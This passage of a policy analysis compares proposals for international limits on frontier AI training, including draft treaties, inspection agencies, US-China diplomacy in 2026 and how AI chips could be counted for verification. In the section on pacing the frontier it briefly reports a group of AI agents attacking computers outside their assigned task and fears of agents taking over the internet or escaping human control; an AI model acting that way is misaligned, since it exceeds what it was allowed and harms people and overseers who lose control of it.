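| Who sits on the council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| How does it decide? | By majority; two-thirds to appoint or dismiss the agency's head | By consensus |
| What say do other members have? | One vote each in a yearly conference that sets policy and the budget | They may suggest changes and attend a review every three years |
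| Who approves a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP? | The agency; 30 days without an answer counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
| Who receives information about declared runs? | The agency, which informs members only if it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who can authorise a challenge inspection? | A majority of the council | The whole council |
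| Who can amend the text? | All members; a single objection blocks a change | The council alone |

The rules on If Anyone Builds It would let other council members send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over the host government's objection. That makes cheating riskier, but it also gives both powers a reason not to sign. The two drafts differ the other way on amendments. The earlier text would let any member block a change to the treaty itself, while the later one would let two governments rewrite it for everybody. The website says its authors are "not policymakers" and have little knowledge of international law, so the voting rules are best read as a first attempt.

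Both drafts nevertheless create a permanent organisation with a director, technical divisions and a budget. The MIRI agreement is closer to New START in who does the inspecting, but New START had no organisation of this kind. In both drafts, states first agree on the limit and then set up a staff to help them check it. By contrast, the IAEA existed before the NPT, and Belfield's agency would exist before any cap. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the treaty or the agency should come first, and partly about whether the agency's staff or the leading governments should make the final decisions.

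### A conditional pause and a general ban

States could also sign a treaty now and pause development only if it became too dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier plans and proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" of this kind. The treaty would allow development above a compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and how their developers manage risk and protect against theft. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

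A government that doubts the danger could sign such a treaty more easily than MIRI's, because it would give up nothing until the evidence contradicted its view. Verification would be harder, however, because auditors would have to judge whether a model's capabilities were too dangerous as well as how much compute went into it. Two rivals might also dispute every finding, since a pause would hurt the company that failed its audit and help its competitors. The conditions would have to be very precise to withstand such disputes, and the network would need people whom both governments trusted.

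In a 2026 article in the online magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, calls for an international ban on superintelligence. The United States would ban it at home and then seek an agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Each member would prevent development on its own territory. If a non-member tried to develop superintelligence, the members could respond together with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Like Belfield, Miotti relies on the small number of chip suppliers and the difficulty of hiding a large data centre.

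Miotti does not specify an inspectorate or a compute threshold for his proposed ban on superintelligence. This helps the campaign, since people can support a ban without agreeing on a number. Miotti points to supporters as far apart politically as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But a state can sincerely deny that it is building superintelligence while it trains ever larger models. The MIRI agreement therefore treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says. A workable ban needs a rule of that kind, which raises most of the questions about caps and inspectors that Miotti leaves open.

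### Would other countries accept it?

Many governments would probably see the treaty as a cartel. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, would decide who could buy chips, build a chip industry or train a medium-sized model. Their companies could go on selling the models they already had, while the cap stopped anyone else from training one on the same scale. Their officials would see the code and training plans of every competitor that applied for approval. France or India might well conclude that the two countries were using safety as an excuse to protect their lead.

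The best reply is that the MIRI agreement's cap would also apply to the two leading powers, whose developers have the most to lose from it, whereas the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the agreement's drawbacks. They expect other states to join once they understand the danger, for security and access to chips, or under pressure from sanctions if necessary.

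The history of the NPT partly supports this reply. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, and other countries complained about a superpower deal. Over the following months, those countries obtained an article on disarmament talks and a first term of 25 years in place of unlimited duration. Nearly every state eventually joined, but France and China, which already had nuclear weapons in 1967, did so only in 1992. The parties to an AI agreement could not wait that long for the next developer to join if it is a couple of years behind.

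The two powers would also need help from the start, because they could not deny chips to outsiders unless the other countries in the chip supply chain cooperated. Scher and colleagues say that states with this kind of leverage may get seats on the Council. Each new seat would make the agreement look fairer, but under the consensus rule it would also add a veto and weaken the main argument for starting with two.

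One solution would be to require consensus only for raising the cap and let a majority of a larger council order inspections, but neither draft does this. A two-power treaty is a plausible way to begin, but without a concession of this kind, other countries have little reason to regard it as theirs.

### More than any arms treaty has obtained

The other large objection is to the limit itself. The cap is below the compute of existing frontier models, and MIRI expects the halt to last for decades if necessary. No arms control treaty has stopped the main line of development in a major civilian industry.

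Scher and colleagues offer several precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the leading navies scrap dozens of large warships. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to remove more than 4,000 warheads from service. A 1990s protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before any army depended on them. Scher and colleagues caution that these cases show only that states can adopt similar measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

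These agreements are weak evidence even of what states will sign. The navies kept their remaining battleships, and both nuclear powers kept enough warheads to destroy each other. Blinding lasers were a minor weapon, and the protocol bans their use and transfer but not research. A closer comparison may be the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments ended most production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those chemicals supported a civilian industry, but manufacturers could develop substitutes, and countries had years to make the change. Nobody has anything that could replace more capable general-purpose models under a ban.

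MIRI answers that the danger is also greater than in any of these cases. Scher and colleagues argue that if there is a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a halt would already be required under ordinary safety standards. A government that accepted the figure might agree, but Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025. They want states to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because controlling how people use such a system would require much more intrusive checks. According to Miotti, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. The MIRI agreement would stop larger successors to such a model, but its main controls would leave the existing one in use.

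Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route, which they call hypothetical. The two governments would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Later they would exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centres each year, and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate a cap and test ways to check it only after taking these steps. The early steps resemble past arms control far more than the final agreement does.

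A two-power treaty also doesn't have to use MIRI's number. The same Council, technical body and mutual inspections could work for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A cluster would then need 1,600 H100s, instead of 16, to reach the cap in two years, so inspectors could ignore many more small sites and most companies would notice little. The objection that a halt is unprecedented would be much weaker. But developers could build much more capable systems under the higher cap, and a government that shared MIRI's fears would doubt that the treaty was still preventing anything.

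## The case for building on existing bodies first

Neither Washington nor Beijing has made the political decision that a new inspection agency or a treaty between them would require. Advocates of starting with existing bodies point out that much of the groundwork can begin without it. Officials can already get to know their counterparts abroad, report accidents in a common format and agree on how to test a model. The methods and people will then be ready if governments later want a limit, and better tests and accident reports will be useful even if they never do.

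### How seismologists prepared the test ban

The strongest precedent is the nuclear test ban. In 1976, with no comprehensive ban in sight, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic recordings. American and Soviet seismologists took part. The group ran international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which stations sent data to experimental centres that tried to locate the same events. When governments negotiated the treaty between 1994 and 1996, they could build on a design that scientists had tried out.

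Governments negotiated the test ban mainly because the Cold War had ended. But the talks took less than three years, partly because the seismologists had already done so much of the technical work. Their group had worked for twenty years and included experts from the rival whose tests the network would have to detect. Governments may not have twenty years to prepare limits on frontier AI, and the main international group of AI testers doesn't include China.

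Incident reports need similar preparation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a forum where participants discussed the risk that different reporting methods would make incidents hard to compare. California and New York have coordinated their incident definitions for this reason. Washington and Beijing, which are setting up a hotline for AI incidents, would need a shared definition too.

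### What the existing bodies can do

Few of the existing bodies include both of the leading AI powers.

| Body | United States | China | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| International evaluation network | Member | Not a member | Methods for testing models |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Takes part | Takes part | Yearly discussion |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Signed in 2024 | Not a signatory | Human rights rules for AI |
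| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a signatory | Founder | Cooperation on AI development |
| IAEA | Member | Member | Nuclear inspection; no mandate for AI |

The evaluation network consists of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a renewed focus on measurement. The members' first joint guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

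The guidance covers how to choose an existing test, reduce the risk that a model has already seen the questions, and draw out its full ability. A badly prompted model can look weaker than it is, so two institutes that prompt it differently may disagree about whether it is dangerous. But the guidance leaves out tests of AI agents, attacks on a model's safeguards, measures of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These would probably be the main issues in a dispute over a dangerous model. The members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

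All this would be more useful for a conditional pause, which depends on test results, than for a cap on training compute. The institutes cannot find a training run that a developer keeps secret. They also answer to their own governments. The American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, the US standards agency NIST (2026).

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members and a three-year remit. In its first report, presented in July 2026, it estimated the American and Chinese shares of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Under a cap, other countries could compare regular estimates like this with what the two powers declared. But the panel cannot compel anyone to give it data, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise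 its evidence.

Governments are supposed to discuss such evidence in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 UN members took part in the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, and a second follows in New York in May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the dialogue lasts two days a year, does not negotiate, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Its mandate covers no sessions after New York. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the Geneva session, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, so it seems that few governments came to Geneva to discuss a limit.

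In its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI did not recommend creating an agency, but it said states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It set no test for when the risks would reach that point, so governments can keep disagreeing about whether they have.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban some uses. They need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it excludes defence and most research and development before a system's release. As a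 result, the treaty does not cover most frontier training. Parties report to a conference of their own representatives, which has no inspectors.

The IAEA has inspectors with a legal right of entry, but its Statute concerns atomic energy and gives them no authority over AI chips. Extending the Statute to AI would require an amendment approved by two-thirds of the members voting at the General Conference and then accepted by two-thirds of all members, or 120 of 180. In 1999 the conference approved a far smaller change, enlarging the Board, and 25 years later too few members had accepted it. The agency could more easily lend its experience, for example by training AI inspectors to seal equipment without exposing a host's secrets.

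### A framework convention with protocols

States could also agree on a limit in stages. They would first sign a framework convention that sets out aims, definitions and a regular conference, and leave the more demanding obligations to later protocols that each state joins separately. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a convention of this kind for AI in 2024.

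For a verified limit, the convention might define training compute and commit its parties to preventing dangerous development. Separate protocols could then cover incident reports, the registration of large chip clusters, and a cap with inspections. A government not yet able to accept the cap could still join the convention and help design the checks.

Starting with a framework convention and adding binding limits later has had mixed results. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research into the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts, followed within two and a half years. States adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first binding targets, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. The United States, then the largest emitter, had joined the convention but never ratified the protocol. China ratified it but,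 as a developing country, had no target. An AI convention could likewise include both leading powers without binding either to a limit.

Camelli and de Mooij prefer a single instrument with six annexes, which governments would negotiate between the two sessions of the UN dialogue. One annex would create a common framework for testing frontier models, and another would help poorer countries get computing power and skills. The package would give governments that mainly want access a reason to accept common tests. But the dialogue has no mandate to negotiate, so governments would first have to change its rules or find another forum. The proposed testing annex also contains no limit on development.

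### Many bodies instead of one

Some analysts doubt that governments will ever give all this work to one institution. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, predicted in 2024 that AI would be governed by a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks.

This forecast has held up well. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. At the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies without creating new frameworks.

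Overlap does little harm when organisations share research or train officials. But inspectors verifying a cap on training must agree on whether a run exceeded it, and a state that could choose between two bodies would have reason to choose the more lenient. Two inspectorates can share the work, as ABACC and the IAEA do, but only under an agreement between them. If separate American-led and Chinese-led organisations each checked their own members, neither power would have much assurance about the other.

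### The calls to build verification tools first

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow progress across all the leading developers, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the number of signatories at 1,224 and stresses that they asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

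This request can appeal to people who are unsure about a limit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they still want the US government to speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement if they needed one. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the two countries begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

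Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers outside their assigned task. He does not want to halt training. He proposes first giving outsiders access inside the companies, then setting common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with China.

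In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have desks, badges, laptops and much the same access as a company's own risk staff. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, examine how it trains models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He writes that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that its evaluators had begun work by November.

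Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to inspection in the existing arrangements. An evaluator who can watch training could probably also tell whether a run stayed below a cap. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Amodei's second essay therefore includes embedded evaluators among its principles for American legislation. A domestic law could require American companies to grant access, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators who answered only to American companies or officials.

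Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory tests before release. A further level would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. He thinks a full pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

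The speed limit is also hard to verify. Amodei's precedent is the American–Soviet talks that limited missiles, whose silos could be counted by satellite. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objects that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators are a partial answer because they are already inside, but only if each country admits people the other trusts.

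Amodei's timetable is also awkward. He fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, yet he argues, according to The Indian Express, that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits with China later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary.

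Others think an agreement doesn't have to wait for verification tools. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the companies, where they could read code, messages and records of computer use. If that would work, governments already have a way to verify a slowdown and lack only the will to agree on one.

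### No right to enter a data centre

None of the existing bodies can send an inspector into a data centre to check a training run without the owner's consent. Only a treaty or a national law can create that right, however many meetings these bodies hold or however good their tests become. The IAEA's first inspectors could visit only particular plants, and states widened their access later by signing the NPT and new safeguards agreements. Supporters of gradual work can fairly cite this history, but the wider access still required new agreements.

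More worryingly, the early steps could replace the later ones. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from a distance. The ban ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and this removed much of the pressure for a full ban. The nuclear powers moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive treaty until 1996.

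The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging yearly declarations in the 1980s and still have no inspectors. The declarations may not be the reason, since the United States had other reasons for rejecting inspections in 2001. But a government under pressure to act on AI could use its membership in a network or dialogue as an excuse not to do more. The UN panel warns in its report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

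Governments could reduce this risk by setting deadlines for the preparatory work. A framework convention, for instance, could require its parties to open talks on a compute protocol within two years. The 20 governments that signed the September call for an international institution could also invite one another's experts to test verification methods in their data centres. Few of these countries host frontier training, but experts can test a method for checking chips on a small cluster, and the tests could begin without permission from Washington or Beijing.

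## The case against binding international limits, and where Washington and Beijing stand

States can prepare for a limit without committing to adopt one. Opponents think states should never adopt one, even with good verification. They argue that a limit would delay large benefits, restrain only those who obey it and give too much power to whoever ran it, to prevent a danger that may not exist. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to a limit.

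### The benefits a limit would delay

If more capable AI models added half a percentage point to the world's yearly economic growth, which is only an assumption, the world economy would be about 5 per cent larger after ten years than without them (1.005^10 ≈ 1.05). At its present size of more than $110 trillion, that is over $5 trillion a year, and the halt MIRI wants could last for decades. President Trump has expressed a similar concern about economic losses. After visiting China in November, he told a Fox News reporter that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

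Part of the gain would remain under a cap, because people could keep using existing models and find new uses for them. Using them would probably also become cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years. But some of that fall came from smaller, better-designed models, and MIRI's agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train. A cap of 10^26 FLOP with no ban on research would prevent less, but it would also sacrifice far less of the gain.

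### A limit binds those who obey it

A government that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats may end up worse off than if neither had signed. Opponents can cite biological weapons, where the United States gave up its programme in 1969 and the Soviet Union expanded its own after signing the 1972 ban.

In September Trump put the American lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said some people thought it was two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On those figures, a secret Chinese project could erase the lead in a year or two if American developers stood still. Chinese officials who expected the United States to cheat would likewise worry about falling further behind. These fears are a good reason to reject unverified promises but a weaker objection to a verified limit, because inspections are meant to catch a cheater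 before it gains a large advantage. Whether inspectors could do that depends heavily on how well they can account for chips.

### Power for incumbents and inspectors

A cap would protect companies that had already passed it, because new competitors could not legally catch up. Supporters reply that compute thresholds affect only the richest developers, which is true of a threshold at 10^26 FLOP. But MIRI's rules would require approval starting at 10^22 FLOP, which even a 16-chip cluster can reach, so many small companies would need approval too.

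Opponents also fear that an inspectorate would itself be too powerful. A body that could enter every frontier laboratory and stop its work would have more power over an industry than any international organisation has now. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to stop the spread of powerful AI concentrates it in a few hands and makes society more fragile. They prefer "resilience", which means strengthening defences such as computer security so that people can cope with widely available AI.

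The IAEA's record suggests that international agencies are more often too weak than too strong. But an AI agency could be both, with great power over a country that imported all its chips and very little over the United States or China.

### The defence of open models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. For many countries this is the only practical way to have advanced AI under their own control. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that rent out computing power. Only 30 of them offer the chips used for AI. A country without these chips can still run a small downloaded model on ordinary servers. Under a training cap, it could keep the models it already had, but nobody could supply new ones trained above the cap.

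Gomes also argues that restricting access without offering a legal alternative moves the risk elsewhere, because people turn to smuggled chips, foreign cloud services and unsupervised models, where their activity is harder to see. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At about $31,000 a chip, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 H100s, more than enough for a secret training run above MIRI's main cap.

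The smugglers were evading American export controls, which China opposes. Under an agreed limit, the governments at both ends of the route would have a duty to stop such smuggling, although a government that was cheating might help the smugglers instead. Gomes still wants international control, with safeguards built into chips and an international body that does for AI something like what the IAEA does for nuclear energy. So someone can defend open models and also support an inspectorate, provided its job is to make openness safer.

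### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power that AI is an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. If he is right, the comparison with the IAEA is weak. Nuclear safeguards are meant to prevent one outcome, a bomb, which requires a few special materials. Inspectors of electricity would have no such outcome to look for, because factories, hospitals and armies all use the same current.

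Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because nobody can control how the technology spreads. He said calls for a complete ban are politically understandable, but verifying one is technically "practically impossible" because advanced projects are secret, the number of users is huge, and people can easily build the same AI into civilian and military systems.

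These objections are strong against policing how people use AI but weaker against a cap on training, because few organisations can afford a frontier training run and users who download a finished model do not need one. Secrecy remains a serious problem, especially in military projects. Kozyulin also considers the Pentagon's attitude important. An agreement that exempted military data centres would leave out some of the projects that rivals fear most.

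### Contested forecasts of danger

Informed people disagree widely about the danger. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. The participants argued for months without closing the gap, though their forecasts predate ChatGPT.

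Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and AI has never caused an extinction. No one has a tested theory for calculating the risk either, so the figures are educated guesses. Opponents of limits add that governments should not give up sure benefits because of a guess.

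A government could accept the superforecasters' low estimate and still think a limit worthwhile, because a 0.38 per cent chance of losing all 8.2 billion people alive today is an expected loss of about 31 million lives. It would also need to believe two things that many opponents doubt: that the limit would remove a good part of the risk, and that enforcing it would not create comparable dangers, such as a war over a suspected data centre.

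Some people in the industry now say they fear losing control of AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 essay that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He wants researchers to depart from what he calls the default path. But no such system exists, and a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that anyone is close to building one.

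### September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

On 1 September a White House official said the United States would urge the G20, the group of major economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The official spoke before a meeting in North Carolina, the first in a series leading to the G20 summit in December. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

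Three weeks later Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed about AI. The table takes the American wording from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese account |
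|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A "China-U.S. AI dialogue" on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The main difference is the name for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Beijing kept writing "AI". Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

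Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI system attacked foreign computers without its government's knowledge. But it would not show whether a government was hiding something, because each side would choose what to report.

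China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Trump was more guarded, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead should not open its work to a rival. Inspectors in American data centres would need that kind of access.

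### November 2026: from Bessent's speech to "joint guardrails"

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would not give either country the right to see the other's test results.

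Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported. At the summit, Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

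A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race.

The only specifics came from Bessent, who said on television that the leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control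 decisions to use nuclear weapons.

None of these steps limits AI development or gives anyone a right to inspect it. The American statements suggest that the Trump administration is even less likely to accept an agency than a bilateral treaty. Trump's remark about "globalist regulation" and the American request to the G20 are both aimed at bodies with many members, whereas he presents the guardrails as a matter for two governments. Xi is friendlier to wide international cooperation, but he uses it to promote open-source AI and help for developing countries, and a strict cap would restrict the models that China wants to share.

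### Chips and the December summit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a rule further restricting China's access took effect on the day the leaders met.

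These restrictions give Washington something to trade for Chinese acceptance of a limit. But they may also lead Beijing to believe that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told the state newspaper Global Times that Washington seemed to want joint management of the risks while keeping its technological advantage, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He would see a cap that preserved the current American lead in much the same way.

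The restrictions may also become less valuable. Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese companies have ordered few Nvidia H200s, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, while the country builds its own chip industry. He thinks the industry is probably many years behind.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami, which the Greek news site myportal.gr lists for 14 and 15 December. The American hosts have put deregulation and AI innovation on the agenda, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. By the end of November, the G20 had published no agreement on limiting frontier AI.

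### How quickly governments can change their minds

Supporters of a limit reply that governments have reversed themselves on arms control before. The INF Treaty is a well-documented case. Moscow rejected an American proposal to ban intermediate-range missiles entirely, and it had long regarded inspections on its territory as spying. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983, as new American missiles arrived in West Germany. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and gradually accepted both the ban and inspections. He and Ronald Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

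The United States also changed its position, but it moved away from broad inspections. Early in 1987 its negotiators proposed inspections almost anywhere on either side's territory. When the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept, American officials worried about Soviet inspectors entering U.S. intelligence sites and weapons factories, and the United States withdrew the proposal.

The INF case shows that a public refusal, such as Trump's, need not last, but it offers less hope that an agreement would follow. Gorbachev could accept a proposal for a complete ban that dated from 1981, while Washington and Beijing have no draft of an AI limit. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons after giving up their shorter-range missiles, whereas a strict AI cap would restrict the technology that Washington and Beijing each consider most important to their future.

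Over four years, the compute needed for a given capability would also fall about 80-fold at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. A cap set at today's figure would then allow developers to build systems it was meant to prevent.

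## Whether computing power can be accounted for as nuclear material is

Nuclear safeguards work because a bomb needs material that inspectors can measure. The comparison with the IAEA therefore depends on whether inspectors could account for AI chips in a similar way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, explains that chips are the best candidate for this because training data and algorithms take up almost no space, while electricity and water have countless other uses. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised, and the number needed for frontier training fills large buildings.

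### Few factories, but millions of chips already sold

Chips have far fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment, as Belfield points out. This would help with accounting, because inspectors could register chips as they left the factory. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. If states also tracked the specialised machines those plants depend on, they could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

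The chips already in use are harder to account for. Millions exist, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Sales records and site visits could locate many, but even a small gap in coverage would matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A registry that covered 99 per cent of them would miss 15,000 to 20,000 chips.

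The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had produced highly enriched uranium for years, and secretly built and dismantled six bombs, before it joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then had to compare old operating records with the uranium that remained. Unlike uranium, missing chips at least become outdated.

### Counting is easier than measuring

Chips are separate items that can carry serial numbers, like sealed fuel assemblies in a power reactor, so counting them involves none of the error that comes with measuring plutonium at a large plant.

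Inspectors would not have to examine every chip either. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and its operator has secretly replaced 1,000 of them with dummies. An inspector who tests 300 chips at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy:

**1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent**

If only 320 chips were missing, the inspector would have to test about 935 for the same chance of detecting the loss. That is still less than 1 per cent of the site's chips, so a small team could do it.

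Several other IAEA methods would work with little change. Seals can show whether anyone has opened a server, and cameras can record chips entering or leaving. Inspectors can compare a new data centre with its drawings to check for hidden rooms. Most large data centres already have cameras and controlled entrances, so the inspectors' main task would be to make sure the operator could not tamper with them.

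AI chips are harder to define than uranium-235, which is a specific isotope, because regulators have to decide which chips count. When the United States set performance limits for exports to China, Nvidia designed chips that fell just below them. An AI agreement would have to count total computing power, perhaps in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and update its list of covered chips as designs changed.

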